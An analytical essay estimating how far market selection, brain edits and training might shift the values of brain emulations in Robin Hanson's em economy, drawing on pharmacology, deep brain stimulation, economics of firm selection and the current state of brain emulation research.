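Alexander is right about the sexual effects of antidepressants. In *Incidence of sexual dysfunction associated with antidepressant agents*, Montejo and colleagues (2001) questioned 1,022 Spanish outpatients who had no sexual problems before treatment, and 71% of those on paroxetine reported some. The study had no placebo group and counted difficulty with orgasm as well as loss of desire, so the effect on desire alone must be smaller.

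*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (Crockett et al., 2015) came closer to measuring a moral value. In the study, 175 healthy volunteers traded money against painful electric shocks. Volunteers on a placebo gave up about 44 pence per shock to spare a stranger and 35 pence to spare themselves. A single dose of citalopram, another antidepressant, raised these amounts to about 73 and 60 pence. It therefore raised the value people placed on sparing a stranger pain by about two thirds, at least in a laboratory and for an afternoon. Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, reduced the amount volunteers gave up for a stranger to about what they gave up for themselves.

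The evidence on stimulants favours Hanson. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 healthy people methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo in separate sessions, and asked them to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack of limited capacity. On the drugs, people spent longer and made more moves, but packed less valuable sets. Those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. Fisher's model predicts something like this when the same edit is given to people who start closer to the best design, and ems would mostly be copies of such people. But this is one small study of single doses, and Alexander has in mind far more selective edits that engineers would tune to each clan.

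Drugs that imitate dopamine, called dopamine agonists, can create drives a person never had. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) surveyed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. Of those taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour or binge eating, compared with 6.9% of the other patients. If everyone has some propensity to such behaviour and it follows a bell curve, the difference amounts to a shift of about half a standard deviation. Doctors did not assign these drugs at random, so some of the gap may reflect who gets them. In many case reports, however, the gambling began after the patient started the drug or raised the dose, and stopped when the dose came down.

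Five in six patients on these drugs had none of the four problems. In an em economy, such variation would mostly be between clans, because copies of one template have the same brain. An edit that causes gambling in one copy would probably cause it in most of the others. Testing the edit on a few copies would therefore show whether the whole clan reacts badly or is one of the few that respond well.

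Electrodes can be more selective than drugs. Denys, Mantione and colleagues (2010) implanted them in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, in 16 people whose obsessive-compulsive disorder had resisted every other treatment. After eight months, their symptom scores had fallen by 46% on average. In a later phase, 14 of the patients were tested with the current on and off, without they or their assessors knowing which. Their scores were 25% lower with it on than with it off. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) described a man with the same kind of implant who had always liked the Rolling Stones. Some months after surgery he began listening only to Johnny Cash, and he went back to his old favourites whenever the battery ran down.

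*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes a woman who could control her own reward. An electrode implanted in her thalamus for chronic pain also produced erotic sensations, and she used it all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that worked the dial. No employer would want to give workers that control. Putting someone else in control of the reward has been tried only on animals. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar and colleagues, 2002) describes steering five rats through unfamiliar terrain by stimulating their whisker areas as cues and their reward pathways as reinforcement. Following left and right cues is much simpler than drafting contracts, where someone has to recognise good work before they can reward it.

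### Adding up many edits

A single crude intervention can shift a drive or trait by roughly half to one standard deviation. Few of those drugs would be chosen as edits to improve good workers, and the ones that were would probably have milder side effects. The total shift also depends on how many edits an em has and whether their side effects push in the same direction.

If an em carries $k$ edits, and each shifts some value by $b$ on average with a spread of $s$ around that average, the total shift has

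$$\text{mean} = k\,b \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{standard deviation} = s\sqrt{k}$$

Fifty edits that each push the desire for leisure up or down at random by 0.1 standard deviations would typically move it by about 0.7 standard deviations in total. Fifty edits that lower it by an average of 0.05 would bring it down by 2.5, more than twice the shift from choosing the original thousand people at a correlation of 0.2. So a small but consistent bias matters much more than larger side effects in random directions. Alexander in effect predicts such a bias, because he thinks most edits that improve work would do so by removing interest in something else. Hanson's points about breaks, wandering minds and friendships suggest the bias would be weak, or might even reverse.

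Random side effects wouldn't cancel out across the workforce either. Every copy of an edited template carries its edits, and rival clans would probably buy many of the same edits. If the fifty most popular edits happened to make people less fond of music, nearly every em would be less fond of music.

Adding up the effects of separate edits gives only a rough estimate. Drugs with similar actions usually have a smaller combined effect than the sum of their separate effects, and the same would probably be true of fifty edits to the same reward circuits. Employers would also reject edits whose side effects they noticed and disliked. Shulman expected employers to test copies exhaustively for loyalty in staged situations, but hardly any would pay to test for changes unrelated to the job, such as whether an accountant still likes music.

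### Trained states as a source of variation

Employers can get new variation without edits, because copies also inherit what a trained em has learned and come to want. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson describes ems that remember a youth of hard work and varied experiences, followed by more leisure as they approach their peak. Trainers would design both periods.

Shulman would search for better training courses the same way as for better edits. Training has an advantage over editing because human brains evolved to learn. A new course rarely leaves a student mentally ill, but a random change to the brain's wiring often might.

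Ordinary experience can change people about as much as some drugs do. *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) combined 207 studies, mostly of psychotherapy. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by 0.37 standard deviations, and emotional stability changed the most. Identical twins' scores on personality tests typically correlate at about 0.5, which suggests how far a whole life can separate two people with the same genes. If measurement error accounts for a fifth of the variance in such scores, experience and accidents of development account for about 30%, which is a spread of roughly 0.55 standard deviations. Copies of an adult em would probably spread less, because their character has already formed.

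Selecting among trained copies can shift a value considerably over several rounds, even if the copies vary only modestly and nobody finds a useful edit. In this example, a few years of varied training makes copies differ in some value by 0.3 standard deviations, and the value correlates at 0.2 with how productive they become. The best of a thousand trainees will be about 3.2 standard deviations above their average in productivity. Keeping only that one shifts the value by $3.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.3$, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Ten rounds would shift it by 1.9, as long as each round of training produces as much variation as the last. This is more than the initial choice of whom to scan would shift it at the same correlation.

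Ageing limits how long this can go on. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries an em can no longer compete with younger ones. Its employer then has to start again from an earlier saved state, which has none of the later changes. Smigrodzki thought engineers could avoid this by keeping an em's important memories and attitudes and removing the rest. Hanson compared that to programmers' attempts to make old software young again by restructuring it, which have had limited success.

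An edit doesn't have this problem, because an engineer can apply it to a young copy straight away, whereas a young copy would have to relearn whatever a veteran had learned. Trainers could put young copies through the course that produced the best veteran and then try to improve on it, but each new template could change only as much as one mind can learn before it grows too rigid to compete.

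## Judge how hard the market selects

The estimates so far assume that employers recognise more productive minds and run more copies of them. How fast this happens depends on how closely a clan's growth follows its productivity. Nobody can measure that in an em economy yet, so the best evidence comes from firms. Like clans, firms differ in productivity, keep many of their ways of working from year to year, and gain share at one another's expense. Economists have argued since 1950 about how strongly markets favour more productive firms.

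### The claim that competition leaves only maximisers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that the usual textbook assumption that firms maximise profit gives managers no guidance when they can't foresee the results of their actions. He suggested looking at results instead of motives. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers intended. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be, although none of the travellers knew.

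Alchian claimed only that survivors are better than their actual competitors, and they may still be far from the best possible. He also thought luck plays a large part in who survives. If two million Parisians paired off and tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when its scores were level again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. So a clan that has lasted a long time may just have been lucky, especially if many clans started.

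Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, which *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes at length. He argued that businesses prosper and expand if they happen to act as a well-informed profit maximiser would, and that the rest shrink unless outsiders keep funding them. He concluded that economists can treat the remaining firms as if they maximised profit. This is the market selection hypothesis. If it held for ems, any value that reduced output even slightly would eventually disappear from the workforce, because clans without it would outgrow the others.

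Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, tested Friedman's reasoning with simple models of an industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that the conclusion turned out to depend on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. One of his objections was that profitable behavior may not be inherited. A firm that makes a profit by accident may not know what it did right, so it can't repeat it and other firms can't learn it. He also thought that selection would be weak wherever competition was weak.

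The inheritance objection is much weaker for ems, because a saved state contains everything that made an em good at its job, whether or not anyone understands what that was. The objection about weak competition applies to ems as much as to firms.

Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson later pointed out that the most profitable way to behave can change as the market changes. Blume and Easley studied this in a model where firms can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. If owners are equally patient, firms that maximise profit drive out those that consistently earn less. But as the winners grow, they change prices, which changes who is most profitable, so the economy may cycle or never settle at all. Similarly, a clan of lawyers could expand and lower the price of legal work, which would reduce its advantage over clans in other trades.

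Friedman's claim still fails when firms can raise money from investors. Investors who misjudge which firms are profitable can keep inefficient firms going for as long as their money lasts, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples these investors grow wealthier.

Even maximising profit can endanger a firm when profits are uncertain. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a result by Dutta and Radner about firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. These firms keep only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt any of them. The firms most likely to survive keep larger reserves than these firms do.

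### How long mistaken investors survive

Whether inefficient firms keep their backers depends on whether investors with wrong beliefs lose their money. Sandroni proved in 2000 that such investors lose their money if everyone is equally patient and markets are complete, meaning that people can bet on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley extended the result to a much wider class of economies in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006).

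The reason is fairly simple. Investors give up wealth in outcomes they think unlikely in exchange for more wealth in outcomes they think likely. Whoever has the odds right ends up holding the most in the outcomes that actually happen. When the same kind of bet repeats independently, each investor has a survival index

$$\kappa = \ln \beta - \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

Here $\beta$ is the investor's patience (the weight they give to spending next period relative to spending now), $p_s$ is the true probability of outcome $s$, and $q_s$ is the probability the investor assigns to it. The sum is zero for an accurate investor and positive for anyone else. In the long run, only investors with the highest index keep any wealth. If all investors have logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of what they spend adds the same satisfaction, the difference between two investors' indexes is also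 the rate at which the ratio of their wealth changes.

Suppose a fair coin decides each bet, and one investor believes it lands heads 60% of the time. The sum comes to 0.020, so after 100 bets this investor will typically have about an eighth of the wealth of an equally patient investor who knows the coin is fair. But if the mistaken investor has a patience of 0.98 and the accurate one 0.95, the difference in patience gives the mistaken investor an advantage of 0.031 per period, which is more than the 0.020 lost to the mistake, so the mistaken investor ends up with all the wealth.

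Selection in actual markets can be very slow. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and an investor's estimate of the average return is wrong by $\delta$, the investor falls behind an accurate one at a rate of $\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ a year. An investor who overestimates the return on shares by two percentage points, when the standard deviation is 16 points, falls behind by 0.8% a year. At that rate, the investor's wealth takes about 89 years to halve relative to the accurate investor's.

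These theorems also have limits. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that the hypothesis holds if either the economy's resources or people's relative risk aversion is bounded, and that economists can't extend it much further. Blume and Easley showed that it can fail when markets are incomplete. Optimists may then push up an asset's price so far that accurate investors prefer to spend their money, save too little and die out.

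Hanson expects prediction markets to be widely used in an em economy, so its markets would probably be more complete than today's. Even so, the theory gives little reason to think that selection through ownership would remove small errors quickly. A harmless belief that never affects a bet would disappear only by chance.

### Do productive firms grow faster?

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which they would not if competition removed inefficient firms quickly. Chad Syverson reported in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces nearly twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Hsieh and Klenow found ratios of more than five to one in China and India in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009). They calculated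 that allocating labour and capital among plants as efficiently as the United States does would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India.

*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) followed 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States through most of the 2000s. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below. Some of that gap reflects better machinery, since the comparison is per worker.

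Large gaps could still be temporary if the best firms were rapidly taking over. In *Corporate performances and market selection* (2010), Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues found little sign of this in large samples of French and Italian firms. More productive firms earned persistently higher profits but grew little faster than the others, if at all. Differences in productivity accounted for only 3–5% of the variance in growth rates. Alex Coad found in 2007 that French manufacturers with higher profits grew only slightly faster afterwards.

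Dosi and colleagues got a higher figure, 14–19%, by also counting past productivity and changes in productivity. The changes mattered more than the levels, but part of their effect is probably reverse causation, because a firm that wins a big order sells more per worker until it hires. The lower figure is therefore a safer basis for estimating selection.

Dosi and colleagues also separated each industry's productivity growth into improvement within firms and shifts of market share between firms. This is close to the split between transmission and selection in Price's equation. Improvement within firms contributed more, and earlier studies of Britain and Canada found that shifts in market share had reduced productivity. If clans behaved like firms, better training and edits would change them more than hiring would.

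Selection seems stronger in some industries than in others. *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) used a survey that followed American firms founded in 2004 through their first eight years. Productivity predicted growth better in services, low-technology industries and industries not dominated by a few large firms. Less productive firms were more likely to close, but productivity explained only a modest part of the closures.

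A low share of variance does not by itself make selection weak in the long run. It means that luck and other differences swamp productivity in any one year, and luck tends to average out if the gap in productivity lasts. What matters for an estimate is how much faster a firm grows for a given lead. If productivity explains a fraction $R^2$ of the variance in growth, this slope is roughly

$$\sqrt{R^2}\;\times\;\frac{\text{standard deviation of yearly growth}}{\text{standard deviation of log productivity}}$$

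With $R^2$ at 4%, Dosi and colleagues' figures for France (0.2 and 0.5) give a slope of 0.08 a year, and their figures for Britain (0.4 and 0.6) give 0.13. At a slope of 0.1, a firm twice as productive as its rival would grow about 7% a year faster and quadruple in size relative to it in 20 years, though few firms keep a twofold lead for that long. The calculation combines results from different samples, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

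### Why selection among ems might be stronger

A firm that employs an exceptional engineer today has only one of her. To expand, it has to hire other engineers, who will mostly be closer to average, and it may lose whatever made it good as it grows. An em firm can run as many copies of the engineer as it has hardware for. Hanson also expects firms to copy whole teams, which would keep the working relationships intact. Even Caplan, who rejects most of Hanson's predictions, agrees that this would help productive firms displace others quickly.

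Employers could also measure productivity much more accurately. If an em's output on a single trial varies by 30% through luck, testing each of two templates once would give almost no evidence of which is 1% more productive. With 7,200 copies of each, the standard error of the difference falls to half a percentage point, small enough to reveal most gaps of that size. The test would be cheap for an employer who plans to run a million copies.

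Hanson also expects failing arrangements to disappear sooner. In his scenario, firms use more performance pay and keep better track records, buildings and equipment don't last as long, and investors make more hostile takeovers. He expects firms to charge lower markups than today, which makes it harder for inefficient firms to survive.

### What could weaken it

Running more copies reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. A trial can show how many reports an em writes in a day, but it gives much less information about whether those reports help the client. Even today, the results of managers' and researchers' work take years to judge.

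Luck may also affect a whole clan at once, for instance if the clan happened to specialise in a trade that then boomed. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists and is occasionally extreme. Over time, the best results in the model come increasingly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

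Copying whole teams also has a drawback, because employers then select teams rather than individuals. If ten members contribute equally and one of them is 10% more productive than usual, the team produces only 1% more. An employer could replace one member at a time and compare the results, but a newcomer would have to learn to work with the other nine.

Licensing could turn a clan's higher productivity into income. Suppose a clan controls the right to copy itself, and its members produce 10% more than their rivals. If it raises its fee until they also cost 10% more, employers gain nothing by switching to it, and the clan gets richer without doing any more of the work. Bottazzi and colleagues found a similar pattern among firms, where productivity showed up in profits more than in growth. Hanson's scenario would allow less of this, because he expects competition between clans to remove most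 wage premiums. A professional body that licensed only certain clans to practise law could prevent employers from switching to any others.

Clans may also have enough power to protect themselves. Hanson expects the best-known clans to discriminate against less common ones. He thinks nepotism would be a worse problem within clans than it is within families today, and that shifting coalitions of clans might dominate the politics of firms and cities. Firms would need strong policies to prevent this. Being early is also an advantage. In simulations by Carroll and Harrison, described in the same introduction, weaker competitors that established themselves first often held their position against stronger ones.

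Governments could weaken selection by limiting how many copies anyone may run. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance, because an employer anywhere could gain by breaking the limit.

### From a productivity gap to a selection advantage

The selection advantage of one type of em over another can be estimated from what each produces per unit of total cost, including hardware, training and pay. The advantage, $g$, is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a 10% lead gives a $g$ of 0.095. If one clan works 12 hours a day and another works 11 at the same cost, $g$ is $\ln(12/11)$, or 0.087. It would be smaller if the extra hour of rest made the 11 working hours more productive, or if the second clan accepted lower pay, though ems have little pay to give up when wages barely cover the hardware.

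The selection advantage is then

$$s = k\,g$$

where $k$ measures how strongly growth responds to productivity over one doubling of the economy. In each doubling, the ratio between the two types' shares of the work changes by a factor of $e^s$. Three different assumptions about the market give a low, middle and high value.

In the **low case**, businesses have no outside investors and grow only from their own earnings. Suppose a typical business turns each unit of resources into 2 over one doubling, and a business with workers who are 10% more productive turns each unit into 2.2. If its owners take half of the extra as income, 2.1 is left to reinvest. The business then gains 5% on its rivals, which makes $k$ about 0.5.

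**In the middle case, markets are as responsive as today's.** The world economy now doubles in about 20 years, and the slope of 0.1 a year comes to about 2 over that time, so $k$ is 2. This assumes that the movement of work between firms would speed up as much as economic growth does. If it sped up as much as thinking does, $k$ would be about 8, because the month in which the economy doubled would contain 83 subjective years at typical speed.

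**High: repeated tests.** Suppose employers review each post $n$ times per doubling. At each review they test the current template against one picked at random from all those doing the same job, and keep the one that scores higher. If the more productive template wins with probability $p$, the advantage is

$$s = n\,(2p-1)$$

If luck makes scores vary by 30%, a template with a 10% lead wins 59% of the time. With one review per subjective decade, $n$ is about 8.3, which gives an advantage of 1.5 and a $k$ of about 16. When the gap is large, the advantage grows more slowly than the gap, because a template can't win more than 100% of its tests.

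| Lead in productivity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

The reference values, which assume a 10% lead, are 0.05, 0.2 and 1.5 per doubling. With each doubling, the ratio of the better type's numbers to its rival's grows by 5% at the low value and by a factor of about 4.5 at the high value. Values outside this range are possible. Testing a hundred copies of each template would raise the high value to about 8 if the test measured what the employer cared about. A clan that charged for its entire lead would have no advantage in hiring.

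The right value depends on the job. The high value suits work where employers can count the output and freely copy the best worker, such as routine programming or bookkeeping. For management, research or work in close-knit teams, even the middle value is on the high side unless employers find much better ways to judge results. These values apply to hiring. Among owners, the advantage also depends on how much of their income they save.

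## Count the rounds of selection before the era ends

The same selection advantage can be negligible or decisive, depending on how often selection repeats. Hanson's figures imply anywhere from ten to 730,000 rounds before the era ends, because a round can mean a doubling of the economy, a career or a day's work.

### Doublings, careers and days

The counts below use Hanson's figures, in which the era lasts one or two calendar years, with monthly doublings, and a typical em runs at a thousand times human speed. Hanson said in an interview that the era would last 1,000 to 2,000 years for a typical em (Future Thinkers, *Robin Hanson*).

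| Round | Length by the clock | Rounds in the era | Kind of selection it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling of the economy | 1 month | 12–24 | Ownership |
| Century-long career | 37 days | 10–20 | Choice among fully trained templates |
| Subjective day | 86 seconds | 365,000–730,000 | Hiring of short-lived copies |

Rounds of selection on ownership are best counted in doublings, because ownership changes only as fast as wealth compounds. For trained templates, the best unit is a career, since trainers learn what a course of training was worth after the trainees reach their peak, and can then design a better one. For short-lived copies, it is a day, because employers can replace them every morning.

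The first two counts are nearly equal because Hanson chose the typical speed to make them so. He told Future Thinkers that jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, so if an em ran much slower than a thousand times human speed, its skills would be out of date before its career ended. An em that ran much faster would notice signal delays when dealing with colleagues across a city tens of kilometres wide. If the economy took a year to double, ems could run twelve times slower and still fit about one career into each doubling.

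Trainers can run ems faster than the typical speed. Because an em's cost rises in proportion to its speed, a century of experience costs about the same at any speed up to a million times human, and at that speed it takes 53 minutes. A lineage could in principle go through 10,000 careers in a year, but its teachers, teammates and practice clients would have to run just as fast, and it could never wait for anything in the outside world. The era has room for ten to twenty ordinary working lives, but training could go through many more.

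### Where the one or two years come from

Hanson estimates the length of the era from economic history. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every thousand years when they farmed, and lately every 15 years. Each era has had a similar number of doublings, roughly seven to ten. If ems bring monthly doublings and the pattern holds, the economy should be due for another jump in growth within a year or two. A critical post, *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, traces his forecast to these past growth rates.

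Hanson admits that nobody understands the pattern well and that it comes from very few cases. Only two of the three eras have ended, and the industrial era's count is still rising. Even if one accepts the pattern, the number of doublings is uncertain by a factor of about three. Ten monthly doublings would take ten months, while an economy that doubled every three weeks would double 17 to 35 times in a year or two.

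Starting the count during the transition into the next era, rather than after it, could double the number of rounds. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting this transition to take roughly a decade. If the growth rate climbs by a constant percentage each year during that decade, from one doubling in 15 years to one a month, the economy doubles about 23 times before the era proper begins. Of those doublings, 15 fall in the last two years, when ems would presumably be doing much of the work.

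Employers might keep choosing among ems after the growth rate changes. The selection described so far would end if engineers learned to rebuild minds thoroughly, or if other software did the work more cheaply. Both depend on research, which Hanson also measures in doublings. Because an em economy can grow simply by making more workers and machines, he expects somewhat less innovation per doubling than today, but at least half as much. On that basis, 12 to 24 doublings would bring as much innovation as 90 to 360 years at the present pace.

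Hanson's interviewer thought the answers would come almost at once, because researchers could live through ten years in a few days. If subjective thinking time sets the pace of research, the era contains 1,000 to 2,000 years of thinking time, and engineers might understand brains well enough to end the era after a few doublings. Hanson's measure seems the better guess for work that needs new factories or physical experiments. Ems studying ems need neither, since they can experiment on copies, so brain editing is where his measure is most likely to underestimate the pace of progress.

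### How long a better type takes to spread

Let $p$ be the share of the work that one type of em does. Its odds, $p/(1-p)$, are the ratio of its work to everyone else's. With each doubling, the logarithm of the odds rises by the selection advantage, $s$. The number of doublings it takes to go from a share of $p_0$ to a share of $p_1$ is therefore

$$t = \frac{1}{s}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

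One clan among a thousand of equal size starts with 0.1% of the work. Its odds start at 1 to 999 and are even when it reaches half, so its log odds must rise by $\ln 999$, or about 6.9. With an advantage of 0.1 per doubling, that takes 69 doublings, far more than the era contains. With an advantage of 0.5, it takes 14. To reach half within 24 doublings, the clan needs an advantage of at least 0.29, and within 12 it needs at least 0.58.

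| Advantage per doubling | Doublings from 0.1% to 50% | Share after 12 doublings | Share after 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 138 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 69 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 35 | 1% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 29% | 99% |
| 1.5 | 5 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The estimates for a 10% lead in productivity ran from 0.05 to 1.5, the full range of this table. At the low and middle values, the era ends before the clan does an eighth of the work.

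The number of doublings also depends on the starting share. If a tenth of the workforce already holds a value, the bracketed term is only 2.2, and an advantage of 0.1 brings the value to half the workforce in 22 doublings. If an edit begins in one em among a billion, the term is 20.7, and reaching half takes 41 doublings even at an advantage of 0.5. Selection through gradual growth can therefore make a common value more common during the era, but it would usually leave a new one rare.

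### Replacing the whole workforce at once

A better template can spread through gradual growth, or an employer can load it onto the machines that ran the old one.

How long that takes depends on how much data an em contains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong written with the help of an AI model, puts the changeable state of a human brain's synapses at three to five petabytes. Holding that much data would take tens of thousands of chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If every chip can receive 50 gigabytes a second (an assumed figure), the whole machine fills in 1.6 seconds. If every copy then passes its state to another machine, doubling the total each time, one em becomes a million in 20 steps, or 32 seconds. At a thousand times human speed, that is about nine subjective hours, so the replacement could happen between one working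 day and the next.

A swap like this raises a template's share of a firm's work from almost zero to 100% in about a minute, far faster than selection could at any plausible value of $s$ per monthly doubling. Only employers who know about the better template and have permission to run it can make the swap. Ownership can't change this way, because nobody can replace the owner of an existing fortune by loading a different mind.

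The pace of selection through hiring depends on how quickly someone can find, train and test a better template. Training is slow when it starts with a young person. An em scanned at 15 needs 35 subjective years to reach 50, the age at which Hanson expects productivity to peak. At typical speed that takes 13 days, so the era has room for 28 to 57 successive generations of this kind. A ten-year course for an adult template, followed by a year of trial work, takes four days and could happen 90 to 180 times.

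Edits need little retraining. A subjective week of tests takes ten minutes, so thousands of such weeks fit into even two doublings. Careful engineers might run each test for a subjective decade to catch insanity or disloyalty that develops slowly, but that would still take under four days. In the earlier example of random edits, 23 rounds halved the em's distance from the best possible design. With decade-long tests, those rounds would take about twelve weeks. Even cautious engineers could finish in the first half of the era, if they could pay for a million test copies that each spend a subjective decade producing little of value.

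Most rounds would change nothing, because the new candidate usually loses. Suppose every candidate is an independent draw from the same pool. The second has a one-half chance of being the best so far, the third a one-third chance, and so on, so the expected number of times a new best appears among $n$ candidates is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

An employer who considered a hundred candidates would replace the workforce about 5 times. One who considered a new candidate every subjective day for two calendar years, 730,000 in all, would replace it only about 14 times, mostly early on. The number rises faster only if each new candidate improves on the current best, as can happen when trainers and engineers start from the winning template. An estimate for hiring should therefore count cycles of improvement, and dozens to a few hundred is a more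 sensible range than hundreds of thousands.

### How close anyone is to an em

None of these rounds can begin until somebody emulates a human brain. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which reproduces what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation could remember the event or notice that it had no memory of it.

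To emulate a brain, researchers need to map its wiring, record its activity and build a working model from the two. They have complete wiring maps, called connectomes, for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain tissue each cover about a cubic millimetre, and in the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Recording is further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually and at the same time. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's roughly 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

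The most advanced models are of flies. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues published a model of all 140,000 or so neurons in a fly's brain. They gave every neuron the same settings and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its value in the wiring map by a single constant. When they stimulated the neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the model much as it does in a feeding fly. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) notes that most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the test and that the model does not fly, learn or court.

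In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said it had connected a complete fly brain emulation to a simulated body and got several behaviours from it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company's published code rests on the 2024 model, and that it had not released the new part, which links the brain to the body. In September, after the release of a connectome that includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensing to moving. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

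Schons, who led the report's project, thinks a good emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish could take another three to eight years. If that succeeds, his optimistic dates are the 2030s for a mouse, for about a billion dollars, and the late 2040s for a human, for tens of billions. He says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives similar dates, but it adds little independent support because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the report. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, researchers expect the mouse's wiring map alone to take another 10 to 15 years. Eon plans to emulate a whole mouse within two years, but the state of the fly models makes that schedule hard to believe.

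In 2024, a team at Fudan University ran a human-sized brain model, though not an emulation. It simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, covering five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of real speed. The team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual neurons.

Two features of early emulations could prevent the kind of selection Hanson describes, even once the emulations work. First, Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulations would be generic, without any particular person's memories or personality. Employers could not choose among clans until scans preserved individuals. Second, most present models keep connection strengths fixed. An em built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, but it could not learn, so trainers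 would have nothing to select. The post also warns that slightly wrong rules for how synapses change might alter an em's emotions and personality the way years on a drug would. The em's values would then shift because of a copying error, before employers had done any selecting.

### If AI arrives first

In his book, Hanson assumed that ems would arrive before human-level AI, based on the rate of progress in AI. He judged that AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, and that the em economy would double many times before AI caught up. Language models now write memos and computer programs for paying customers, but no one has yet emulated a fly's brain.

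*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* forecasts that AI will match humans generally within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Either way, this would happen before the optimistic date for a human em. A very capable AI would then speed up brain research, but the post estimates that a human em would still take about another year, and at least six months. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before experiments can begin, tissue takes weeks to prepare, and a careful team would emulate a mouse before destroying a human brain.

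By then ems would have a much cheaper competitor in AI. The post estimates that one em running at human speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 top AI chips of the early 2020s, at about $40,000 an hour. A skilled human worker costs about $200 an hour, and a current language model can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. The em would also be slow, because its chips have to exchange results for every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and the author doubts they could do so at more than about five times human speed.

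These figures are rough, and they describe chips not designed for ems. Hanson assumed specialised hardware and decades of further progress. At a thousand times human speed, each exchange would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so a compact machine built for the purpose might manage it. The speed limit is therefore weak evidence about later ems. Better hardware does less to weaken the argument about cost, because cheaper computing would make AI cheaper too. Ems would win back work only where customers insisted on a human mind, or if AI turned out to need nearly as much computing as a whole brain.

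If the speed limit held anyway, the count in the table at the start would fall. At one to five times human speed, an era of one or two years contains between one and ten subjective years. No em would finish a career in that time, and the 730,000 subjective days would drop to at most 3,650.

If AI arrives before ems and does the work, there are almost no rounds of selection. Choosing whom to copy could still cause some change, since somebody would decide whose brain to scan. The post considers a world in which governments halt AI development and use copies of trusted people instead, and its author gives this a chance of about 1%. In that world, the people choosing would look for trustworthiness, so the correlations between values and job performance would no longer predict the shift. There would also be few ems to choose among. The post calculates that 1% of the world's AI chips in 2027 could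 run about 50.

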